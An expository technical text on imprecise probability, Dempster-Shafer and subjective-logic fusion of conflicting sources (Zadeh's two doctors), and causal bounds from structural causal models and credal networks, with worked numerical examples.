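Most replies dispute the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. A member who gives the claim a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if the claim lands face up and to 0.1 if its denial does. The average is 1/2, as reflection requires, and the same holds for every member. The two intervals look alike, but the sets behind them differ, because the member at 0.9 in one case is at 0.1 in the other. The committee as a whole responds as a group of reasonable people with different views about the claim would.

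This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is still odd to be worse informed after any possible report. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires the credal set to contain a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent, which helps to explain the oddity. In the lamp example, that distribution gives the two wirings equal chances, so the light gives no information about the pump. A lit lamp is evidence of a fault under the distributions on one side of it and of a sound pump under those on the other. Dilation is therefore a sign that the evidence could point either way. A network builder who finds it has a source with no established meaning, and can leave that source out or find out how it works.

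Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways of avoiding dilation: using a different updating rule, or banning the credal sets that allow it. Dempster's rule is the obvious candidate for the first, but Gong and Meng show that it can produce unsupported precision and sure losses. In the coin example, it narrows the unknown coin's probability from the interval 0 to 1 to exactly 1/2, whichever report is received. In the three prisoners puzzle, it raises prisoner a's chance of going free from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives. Somebody who bets on those figures will sell a ticket that pays £1 on a's release for 34p before the jailer speaks and buy it back for 49p afterwards, for a certain loss of 15p. Credal updating never leads to a sure loss, though it is the most prone to dilation of the three rules they compare. A uniform prior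 avoids both dilation and sure loss, but using one means claiming to know that the lamp is as likely to be wired one way as the other.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that suggest people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays £1 if the marble drawn has one of the listed colours.

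| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single probability distribution can explain both choices if people maximise their expected winnings. Preferring I to II means that red is more probable than blue. Preferring IV to III means that "blue or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and so that blue is more probable than red. With a uniform prior over the number of blue marbles, red and blue both have probability 1/3, and a Bayesian has no preference in either pair. Keeping a second-order distribution does not change this, because only its mean affects the value of the bet.

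With a credal set, or equivalently a mass of 1/3 on red and 2/3 on "blue or yellow", the common choices make sense for anyone who compares the bets by their worst-case chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 against 0 in the first pair of bets and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second.

It's less clear that the choices are wise. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested in 2009 that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on blue may well have arranged for there to be few blue marbles. On that account, a single probability plus some suspicion explains the choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people had assumed. So the urn example shows that imprecise probabilities can describe a common and defensible attitude, but not that a rational person must have it.

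### Should probabilities be sharp?

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has an imprecise probability. Elga starts with a case that seems to call for one. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is natural to put the probability that the next item is also toothpaste at something like 0.1 to 0.8. Elga then offers two bets on a claim H, one right after the other.

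| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. The argument has four steps.

1. A rational person who cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming and will learn nothing about H in between accepts at least one of them.
2. Someone with a single probability always does so. Bet A is worth refusing only if H has a probability of at least 0.6, and bet B only if it has a probability of at most 0.4.
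3. For someone whose probability runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected gain from bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and from bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly worth taking, so the natural rule allows this person to refuse each of them, and therefore both.
4. No acceptable rule forbids refusing both while leaving the probability imprecise.

Most of the paper defends the fourth step against three alternatives. The first is to value every bet at the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste would then be worth exactly $45, even though the evidence is too thin to fix a probability. The second is to say that refusing bet A narrows the probability to between 0.6 and 0.8, but then choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket would make a person more confident of rain. The third is to forbid refusing bet A and then bet B. Against this, Elga compares two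 situations for a woman called Sally, who has just refused bet A in one and has only ever heard of bet B in the other. Accepting bet B has the same consequences for her money in both, and she cares only about money, so rationality can't require her to accept it in one and not the other.

The fourth step turned out to be false. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case escapes the argument, as Sahlin and Weirich had pointed out. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead sees that accepting A will lead to accepting B, for a sure $5, and that refusing A will lead to refusing B, for nothing, and so accepts A. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also challenges Elga's case against imprecise models.

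The rule can require people to pay to avoid information, as Elga mentions. In the two-coin example, suppose you can buy a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the fair coin shows heads. The ticket is worth 50p to you, so you expect to gain 10p. If you first hear that the coins match, the worst case is that heads has probability 0, so you refuse the ticket. You would therefore pay up to 10p not to hear the report. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with exact probabilities. Because of dilation, this can fail for someone with imprecise probabilities.

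Others, such as Bradley and Steele (2014) in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject the first step. They argue that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must connect one choice with the next, and that reasonable sequences of choices don't require exact probabilities. However, refusing both bets is hard to defend for a person with full foresight, and Elga admits he has no argument for the premise beyond inviting readers to imagine the case. A more general reply is that the argument proves too much, because a similar pair of offers would show that people are also irrational when they can't rank two careers or two friendships.

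Elga's conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. It requires each person to have one probability, but leaves open whether people with the same evidence must have the same one. By that standard, every member of Kent's Board could have been perfectly rational about the "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, however far apart their odds were.

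## What each approach does with sources that contradict each other

Anyone acting on judgements as far apart as those of Kent's Board must combine them somehow, and the result depends heavily on the method. Verbert and colleagues list conflict between sources as a separate kind of uncertainty, alongside randomness, incompleteness and imprecision, and name Dempster-Shafer theory as the framework tailored to it. Yet the best-known example of a combination that seems to go wrong is used against Dempster's rule.

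Zadeh published it in 1984, in a review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine a patient who has one of three conditions. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses:

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
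| Tumour (0.01) | Contradiction: 0.0099 | Tumour: 0.0001 |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.9999 of combined mass that is contradictory and rescales the remaining 0.0001, all of it on a tumour, to 1. The combined result therefore gives a tumour probability 1, though both doctors thought one very unlikely. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and multiplies the doctors' figures as likelihoods gets the same answer, because the products are 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumour.

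A small change in the inputs also removes the certainty about a tumour. *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) gives an example in which each source moves 0.01 of its belief from its preferred diagnosis to "any of the three". The combined belief in a tumour then drops from 1 to 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get 0.49 each.

### The defence and the rejoinder

Dempster's answer is correct if both doctors are right about what they exclude. The meningitis doctor gives concussion zero probability and the concussion doctor gives meningitis zero probability, so a tumour is the only diagnosis left. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, credits Haenni with showing in 2005 that the problem is how the example models the situation, not the rule.

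Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, derives the rule from explicit conditions. Two of them are hard to reject: contradictory combinations of reports get probability zero, and so does any combination that includes something a source considers impossible. These two conditions determine the result for Zadeh's doctors, because three of the four cells in the table are contradictions and the fourth must therefore have probability 1, whatever one assumes about independence.

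Jøsang shows that the same numbers can produce a sensible result when the question is different. Alice and Bob want to see a film together. Each gives a different film 0.99 and refuses the other's favourite, and both give a third film 0.01. They should see the third film because it is the only one both accept.

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, conclude that some evidence cannot be combined at all. They consider two sources combinable only if a table with one row per individual and one column per source could be filled in without a contradiction in any row. Suppose one doctor gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and another gives it none. For 100 patients, the first doctor's column would have 99 entries of "meningitis" and the second's would have none, so at least 99 rows would contain a contradiction. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be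 Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies that this restriction disappears if each source's masses are conditional. One doctor's figures could then describe patients with a stiff neck, and the other's could describe patients who have had a fall. But the patient being diagnosed has a stiff neck and has had a fall, and neither doctor's figures give much information about that much smaller group.

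*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory by Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and did not explain why the answer ignores the input numbers. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) illustrates the second objection by showing that Dempster's rule returns a tumour with certainty for any positive masses the doctors give it, whether 0.01 each or 0.5 each. But the zero masses explain this too, since a tumour is the only diagnosis neither doctor has excluded. Dezert, Tchamova and Han also built an electronic circuit to combine two such sources physically, and they say that its output invalidates Dempster's result. However, a circuit can only show what happens under the mechanism its designers chose, and nobody claims that every physical mechanism follows Dempster's rule.

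The defence is logically valid, but its premise is hard to believe of real doctors. A doctor who writes 0.99 and 0.01 has probably not established that concussion is impossible, and when two such doctors disagree completely, the natural conclusion is that one of them has made a mistake.

### Keeping the contradictory mass

Several rules multiply the masses as Dempster's does and then put the contradictory part somewhere instead of discarding it. Others average the two opinions.

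| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Mass on larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "any of them" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each other pair |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | None |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | None |
| Proportional redistribution (PCR5) | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | None |
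| Discounting to 0.9, then Dempster | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 on "any of them" |

Ronald Yager's rule treats a contradiction as no information, so the result is almost vacuous, but it depends on the order of combination. Suppose a third doctor agrees exactly with the meningitis doctor. If the analyst combines the two original doctors first and then adds the third, meningitis gets 0.99. If the analyst combines the two who agree first and then adds the concussion doctor, meningitis gets 0, concussion 0.02 and "any of them" 0.98. Combining all three at once avoids the problem, but the analyst then has to keep every original report and start again whenever a new one arrives. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order, but here it makes a tumour certain, and the tumour would remain certain even if a hundred more doctors gave the same report as the meningitis doctor.

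Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that at least one of two contradictory sources is right, and assigns the product of their masses to "one or the other". This is perhaps the most natural summary of the doctors' opinions. The result also depends on the order in which the sources are combined. Adding the third doctor last gives meningitis 0.98, while adding the concussion doctor last puts 0.97 on "meningitis or concussion". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* repeats the example with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule still gives a tumour 1, while Dubois and Prade's puts 0.81 on "one or the other" of the two favoured diagnoses.

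Averaging assumes that the sources deserve equal weight and that their agreement adds no evidence. Two doctors who each give meningitis 0.6 still give it 0.6 together, even if they ran separate tests. Catherine Murphy proposes averaging the reports and then combining the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for each source after the first, so that agreement strengthens the result. The analyst must average all the reports at once, because averaging in stages gives the last one too much weight.

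Proportional conflict redistribution returns each contradictory product to the two diagnoses that produced it, in proportion to their masses. The 0.9801 splits evenly between meningitis and concussion. Of each 0.0099, the doctor's preferred diagnosis gets 99 per cent and the tumour gets 1 per cent, so the tumour ends with 0.0001 + 2 × 0.000099, or about 0.0003. This is about thirty times less than the probability each doctor gave it, although the tumour is the only diagnosis on which they agree. Murphy's rule has a similar effect. The results of PCR5, the most common version of proportional conflict redistribution, also depend on the order in which sources are combined. A hospital that scans for tumours when the probability is above 0.5 per cent would scan if it averaged the reports, but not if it used either of these rules.

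Smets proposed leaving the contradictory mass on the empty set. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as an open-world assumption, under which the true diagnosis may not be on the list. El-Mahassni, in *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination for Fusion of Imprecision Data*, illustrates the opposite, closed-world assumption with sensors that already have a record of every kind of cyberattack. The open-world assumption is reasonable because the patient may well have a fourth condition, but Wilson points out that an analyst can add "something else" to the list of states and keep the ordinary rule.

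Possibility theory offers the same choice. If each doctor assigns possibility 1 to their preferred diagnosis, 0.01 to a tumour and 0 to the diagnosis they exclude, then taking the smaller of the two degrees for each diagnosis leaves only the tumour possible. Taking the larger leaves meningitis and concussion fully possible.

### Allowing for a doctor's mistakes

Discounting addresses the implausible premise by weakening each doctor's report, as the manager did with the fitter's. At a reliability of 0.9, the meningitis doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for "any of them". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.469 each, regardless of the order in which the reports are combined. Adding the third doctor's report raises meningitis to 0.905.

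*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't solve the problem, because the rule stays the same and the analyst has no theory for judging beforehand when to trust its result. The reliability does have to come from outside the calculation, for example from the doctors' past diagnoses. But a Bayesian version shows that it doesn't have to be chosen as carefully as this suggests.

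In a Bayesian network, each doctor's reliability is a variable with an arrow into that doctor's report, alongside the arrow from the disease. Suppose a doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, in which case the figures in the report are the likelihoods. Otherwise the report is uninformative, with a likelihood of 1/3 for every disease. Then

meningitis: (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1/3) × (0.1 × 1/3) = 0.0308

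concussion: the same

tumour: (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1/3)² = 0.0018

With a uniform prior, dividing by the total gives meningitis and concussion a probability of 0.486 each and a tumour 0.028. Each doctor's probability of being reliable falls from 0.9 to 0.47, and the probability that both are reliable falls from 0.81 to about 1 in 800. None of the rules in the table revises the reliability of its sources in this way.

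Changing the reliability shows how good the doctors must be for Dempster's original answer to hold.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.139 |
| 0.9999 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A tumour becomes the most probable diagnosis only when each doctor's reliability exceeds about 0.9997. The answer hardly changes between 0.9 and 0.99, so a rough estimate of reliability is enough for any ordinary doctor. The model assumes that the doctors make mistakes independently. If both relied on the same mislabelled blood sample, the analyst would need to add a variable for the sample, with arrows into both reports.

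### Intersecting or widening credal sets

Each doctor has given an exact distribution, so each credal set has one member, and the two members differ. An analyst who trusts both doctors completely would take the intersection of the sets, but it is empty because meningitis and concussion would each need a probability of at least 0.99. Credal networks therefore give no answer where Dempster's rule gives a confident one, though the empty intersection is at least a clear warning that the doctors conflict.

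The usual alternative is the convex hull of the two distributions, which allows meningitis and concussion each to have any probability between 0 and 0.99. The order of combination doesn't matter. A majority has no effect either, so a hundred more doctors who agreed with the meningitis doctor would leave the hull unchanged. A tumour keeps a probability of exactly 0.01, which looks too precise when at least one of the two doctors must be badly mistaken.

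Discounting helps less with credal sets than with masses. At a reliability of 0.9, each doctor's set contains every mixture of 90% the doctor's own distribution and 10% any distribution. The meningitis doctor's set requires a probability of at least 0.891 for meningitis, while the concussion doctor's set allows at most 0.1, so the intersection is still empty. The two sets first meet when the reliability falls to 0.503, which treats each doctor as about equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

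A mixed strategy is to intersect the sources when they are compatible and widen when they are not. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) studies it for groups of agents that each hold a set of states they consider possible. Three principles lead to it:

1. If two sets overlap, the result lies inside both.
2. The result contains everything the sets share and nothing outside their union.
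3. Subject to these two conditions, the result is as imprecise as possible.

The paper also defines more cautious versions, which use a threshold for how similar two sets must be, and reports that imprecise fusion improves what the agents learn together. However, the result depends on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose one doctor says "meningitis", another "concussion" and a third "concussion or tumour". Combining the first two and then the third gives "concussion", while combining the last two and then the first gives "meningitis or concussion".

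### Fusing opinions

Subjective logic has several fusion rules, which Jøsang matches to different situations. Constraint fusion is Dempster's rule with base rates added. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence behind the opinions, and averaging fusion takes its mean. For two opinions, cumulative fusion gives

belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Averaging fusion uses u₁ + u₂ as the denominator in both lines and doubles the numerator of the uncertainty.

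The doctors' opinions in Zadeh's original example have no uncertainty, so the cumulative and averaging formulas both give 0/0. Jøsang takes a limit that weights the doctors equally, and both rules then give 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, while constraint fusion gives a tumour a belief of 1. The rules are easier to compare if each doctor's opinion has an uncertainty of 0.1, which corresponds to 18 observations.

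| Rule | Two doctors: meningitis, concussion, uncertainty | With a third who says meningitis |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0.469, 0.469, 0.053 | 0.905, 0.083, 0.009 |
| Cumulative | 0.469, 0.469, 0.053 | 0.636, 0.318, 0.036 |
| Averaging | 0.446, 0.446, 0.100 | 0.594, 0.297, 0.100 |

With two doctors, constraint and cumulative fusion agree almost exactly. With a third, they differ because cumulative fusion treats the reports as pooled cases, about two thirds of which were meningitis, while constraint fusion treats them as evidence about one patient with one disease, so a second vote for meningitis multiplies its odds. Cumulative fusion suits an unknown rate, such as the pump's fault rate when different inspectors have opened different pumps. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, make a similar point about a telephone network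 that tracks a subscriber. Cumulative fusion of its records shows where the subscriber usually is, but not necessarily where they are now.

Cumulative fusion also becomes more confident when its sources disagree. The doctors' uncertainty falls from 0.1 to 0.053, although the second report should make anyone less sure of the first. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), which uses the rule to combine data labellers' judgements, notes that uncertainty tends towards zero as more opinions come in. This is reasonable for estimating how often labellers choose each label, but not for finding the right label. One correction, which Jøsang calls uncertainty maximisation, keeps the projected probabilities and converts as much belief as possible into uncertainty. For Zadeh's original figures it gives 0.485, 0.485 and 0, with an uncertainty of 0.03, so the disagreement still adds very little doubt.

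Small differences in stated uncertainty can strongly affect the fused result. In another of Jøsang's variations, one source gives the first option 0.98 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and the other gives the third option 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.09. Cumulative fusion gives the first option 0.89 and the third 0.09. The two uncertainties correspond to 198 observations and about 20, a gap few doctors would intend by saying they were very sure and fairly sure.

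Averaging fusion is the rule for sources that share evidence, such as jurors who have heard the same trial. Its weakness is that vacuous opinions, which contribute no evidence, dilute the result. If a colleague with a vacuous opinion joins the meningitis doctor, the belief in meningitis falls from 0.891 to 0.81. *PaTAS* proves that repeated averaging with a vacuous opinion reduces the belief to zero, whereas cumulative fusion ignores such opinions. Weighted fusion, another of Jøsang's rules, also ignores them but still does not treat agreement as extra evidence.

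### Choosing a fusion rule

Jøsang's procedure for choosing among these rules is a short series of questions:

1. Should two totally contradictory opinions have a combined result at all? If not, use constraint fusion.
2. Should two identical opinions leave the result unchanged? If not, because they rest on separate evidence, use cumulative fusion.
3. Should a source with no opinion weaken the result? If so, use averaging fusion.
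4. If not, use weighted fusion, and decide whether disagreement should become belief in "one or the other".

For Zadeh's doctors, Jøsang recommends the last option, which puts 0.99 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.01 on a tumour. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) sorts rules by similar facts about the sources. Dempster's rule is for distinct and reliable sources. The disjunctive rule, which takes unions instead of intersections, is for distinct sources of which at least one is reliable. For Zadeh's doctors, it gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule. The paper then uses possibility theory to build rules for sources that are not distinct.

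Several recent applications use cumulative fusion because they treat their sources as independent, which may or may not be true in a given case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses it to combine separate pieces of evidence for one safety claim. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) uses it to combine three kinds of evidence about whether a chatbot's statement is true.

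Other recent methods are designed specifically for conflict. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) drops Dempster's rule because its classifiers are likely to disagree, and moves contradictory mass to predefined groups of targets. Two classifiers that disagreed about the type of helicopter would still support "helicopter". *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) weights each source by its long-run reliability and by how much it currently conflicts with the others. The second weight favours the majority, so it can reduce the influence of the only source that has detected something new.

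Designers of new rules often test them on Zadeh's example. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) reports a mass of 0.4999 on each of the two disputed diagnoses and calls this result far better than those of the other methods it compares. But Murphy's rule and proportional redistribution also give 0.4999, and the patient's true diagnosis is unknown. Jøsang, Costa and Blasch warn against trusting a rule because one result looks right. For example, multiplying the numbers of apples in two baskets instead of adding them gives the correct total if each basket holds two. A fairer test would use many cases with known outcomes and check how often each diagnosis was correct when the rule gave it a particular probability.

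## Predicting the effect of an action

Predicting what will happen after a pump is repaired is a different problem from deciding which of several contradictory reports about it to believe. An intervention do(X = x) represents an action such as a repair by removing the arrows into X, giving the value x probability 1 and leaving all the other tables unchanged.

In the pump example, the Bayesian estimates are 0.2 for the probability of a fault, 0.7 for a leak given a fault, and 0.1 for a leak without one. Finding the pump dry lowers the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.06 / 0.78 = 0.077, because faulty pumps usually leak. Plugging the pump also makes it dry, but it cuts the arrow from fault to leak, so the probability of a fault stays at 0.2. The probability of a leak is 0.1 whether a mechanic repairs the fault or an inspector finds that there is none, because nothing in this graph causes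 the fault, so there is no arrow to cut.

### Seeing and doing with a common cause

Observing a cause and setting it by intervention can also lead to different predictions of its effect if something else influences both the cause and the effect. In *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) analyse a table of 700 patients taken from Mueller and colleagues.

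| Recovered | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 114 of 116 (98%) | 313 of 354 (88%) |
| Women | 13 of 120 (11%) | 1 of 110 (1%) |
| All | 127 of 236 (54%) | 314 of 464 (68%) |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients overall, but less often within each sex. The totals are misleading because 75 per cent of the men received the treatment, compared with only 48 per cent of the women, and men were far more likely to recover with or without it.

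Suppose gender is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Treating everybody cuts the arrow from gender to treatment, so the group being treated has the same mix as the whole sample, 470 men to 230 women:

P(recovery | do(treated)) = 313/354 × 470/700 + 1/110 × 230/700 = 0.597

The same sum for do(untreated) gives 0.695. Treatment therefore lowers the chance of recovery by 0.099, although the raw chance is 0.139 higher with treatment (0.677) than without it (0.538).

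An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which comparison to use. If the rows were "low" and "high" blood pressure after the treatment, and the treatment worked partly by changing blood pressure, the raw comparison would be correct (again assuming no other common causes).

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which for the pump look like this:

1. Observation: this pump leaks, so how probable is a fault?
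2. Intervention: how probable is a leak if we repair the fault?
3. Counterfactual: this faulty pump leaked, so would it have stayed dry without the fault?

Answering the observational question requires only the correct joint distribution, while the interventional question also requires the arrows to be causal. The counterfactual question requires knowing how the same pump would have behaved under conditions that did not occur, information that no table in the network contains.

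A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the data together determine a single value for it. Otherwise it stays uncertain no matter how much data is collected, as Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020) point out in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*. The effect of the treatment is identifiable because the table records gender.

An unrecorded common cause often prevents identification, but not always. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2015), in *Causal Compositional Models in Valuation-Based Systems with Examples in Specific Theories*, work through a chain from X to Y to Z in which a hidden variable affects both X and Z. The hidden variable has no direct influence on Y, so an analyst can estimate the two links separately and join them:

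P(z | do(x)) = sum over y of P(y | x) × [ sum over x′ of P(z | x′, y) P(x′) ]

In one numerical example, the probability that Z = 0 is 0.333 after observing X = 0 and 0.348 after setting X to 0. Both figures come from data on X, Y and Z alone.

### How many people the treatment helps

In *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer*, Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues (2025) take the same two overall rates as chances of survival, 0.538 without treatment and 0.677 with it. They assume that treatment and survival have no common cause, as if a coin toss had decided who was treated, so the average effect is exactly 0.677 − 0.538 = 0.139. They use these rates to ask what share of people survive only if treated, which is a counterfactual question.

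Everybody belongs to one of four response types.

| Type | Untreated | Treated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | Dies | Dies | r₀ |
| Helped | Dies | Survives | r₁ |
| Harmed | Survives | Dies | r₂ |
| Safe | Survives | Survives | r₃ |

Nobody can see a person's type, because each person is either treated or not. The data fix only four sums:

r₀ + r₁ = 0.462 (deaths without treatment)

r₂ + r₃ = 0.538 (survival without treatment)

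r₀ + r₂ = 0.323 (deaths with treatment)

r₁ + r₃ = 0.677 (survival with treatment)

One of these equations follows from the other three, which leaves one unknown free. In terms of r₂, the others are r₁ = 0.139 + r₂, r₀ = 0.323 − r₂ and r₃ = 0.538 − r₂. No share can be negative, so r₂ lies between 0 and 0.323, and r₁ between 0.139 and 0.462.

So among 1,000 patients the treatment may save 139 and kill nobody, or it may save 462 and kill 323. Both possibilities fit the data perfectly, and a larger trial of the same design would not distinguish them. If doctors have good reason to think that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, r₂ is 0 and the share of patients it saves is exactly 0.139. The difference doesn't matter to a health service that only wants to maximise survival, but it does matter to a court that has to decide whether the treatment killed a particular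 patient.

The pump's rig runs were interventions, so they allow the same calculation. The leak rate was 0.7 with the fault and 0.1 without it, so the proportion of pumps that would leak with the fault and stay dry without it is between 0.6 and 0.7. Dividing this range by 0.7 answers the counterfactual question above. If a faulty pump leaked, the probability that it would have stayed dry without the fault is between 0.86 and 1.

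If the leak rates are known only to within their credal intervals, 0.6–0.8 and 0.05–0.15, the range for the share widens to 0.45–0.8. More rig runs would narrow it, but no further than 0.6–0.7 if the rates turned out to be 0.7 and 0.1. The rig cannot reduce the remaining epistemic uncertainty.

### Structural causal models as credal networks

The response types are a simple case of a structural causal model. In such a model, each observed variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and an unobserved background variable, and all the randomness comes from the background variables. Here the background variable is the person's type.

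Usually the analyst has data on the observed variables but no direct knowledge of the background ones. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas proved that the model is then a credal network. Each observed probability is the sum of the probabilities of the background states that produce it, as in the four equations above. These equations are linear, so their solutions form a credal set. The functions become probability tables containing only zeros and ones. The bounds over the network's strong extension are exactly the bounds on the causal quantity, and the lower and upper bounds are equal if the quantity is identifiable.

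Counterfactuals need one more device, the twin network, which Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. It contains two copies of the observed variables attached to the same background variables. To find the share of people helped, the analyst sets one copy to "treated" and the other to "untreated", and computes the probability that a person survives in the first and dies in the second.

The theorem also covers hidden common causes, which are background variables with arrows into several observed ones. It gives a compact network as long as no observed variable has more than one background cause. Otherwise, an analyst can merge background variables, but the number of states then grows exponentially. Zaffalon and colleagues use the equivalence to show that even computing the effect of an intervention is NP-hard in polytrees.

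The bounds depend heavily on the graph. The 700 patients give three different results under three assumptions about common causes.

| Common causes of treatment and recovery | Average effect | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 0.139 to 0.462 |
| Gender only | −0.099 | 0 to 0.015 |
| Any, all unrecorded | −0.396 to 0.604 | 0 to 0.604 |

With gender in the graph, at most 1.7 per cent of men and 0.9 per cent of women can belong to the helped type, because only 2 of 116 untreated men failed to recover and only 1 of 110 treated women recovered. The interval under "none" doesn't overlap the interval with gender included, so using an interval gives no protection against a missing arrow.

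The last row is the safe answer for someone who suspects hidden causes but has no data on them. It assumes nothing about how the 236 untreated patients would have responded to treatment, so the chance of recovery under do(treated) ranges from 314/700 if none of them would have recovered to 550/700 if all of them would have. This range does not show whether the treatment helps or harms.

Zaffalon and colleagues warn that the bounds take the sample's proportions as exact and may fail if the true proportions differ. They construct a model that could have produced the same table, but in which the treatment helps a share of 0.15, ten times the upper bound. The warning is fair for small samples, but the example is not strong, because 47 per cent of treated women recover in their model, which makes the observed 1 recovery in 110 practically impossible. An analyst worried about sampling can also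 put intervals on the proportions, as in the pump example.

### Computing the bounds

Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013), first presented in 1994, treats the shares as unknowns in a linear programme and finds the smallest and largest values of the causal quantity consistent with the equations. If a hidden cause may link treatment and recovery, the programme has eight unknowns, one for each combination of treatment and response type, and these bounds are exact. The number of unknowns soon becomes unmanageable, though, because a yes-or-no variable has 4 response types with one yes-or-no cause, 16 with two and 65,536 with four.

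Some questions don't fit a linear programme. For example, the chance that two counterfactuals in separate parts of a graph both hold is a product of two unknown quantities, so it isn't linear. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) gives conditions that an analyst can check on the graph to determine exactly when one linear programme yields the tightest bounds. The criterion applies to graphs in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. Bellot's software uses slower, non-linear solvers in other cases.

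Zaffalon and colleagues approximate the bounds with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for incomplete records, by treating each person's type as a missing entry:

1. Start from random probabilities for the types.
2. For every record, work out how probable each type is, given what the record shows.
3. Average these probabilities over all the records and use the result as the new starting point.
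4. Repeat until the fit to the data stops improving.

Each run finds one model that fits the data, which gives one value for the causal quantity. The analyst does many runs from random starting points and reports the lowest and highest values. A run that fits the data perfectly gives a value within the true bounds, so the reported range can be too narrow but not too wide. In a teaching network about lung disease, the share of people for whom smoking determines whether they are breathless has exact bounds of 0.23 and 0.53, and 71 runs gave a range of 0.24 to 0.51. On 101 random models with 5 to 19 variables, fewer than 200 runs usually brought the error below a tenth of the interval's width.

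They also applied the method to a model of where terminally ill cancer patients die, in which one variable has 65,536 response types. Home assistance determined whether the patient died at home or in an institution for 30 to 31% of patients. The patient's awareness of approaching death did so for 3 to 10%, and the family's awareness for 6 to 10%. The gap is large enough that home assistance would probably still rank first if the true bounds were slightly wider.

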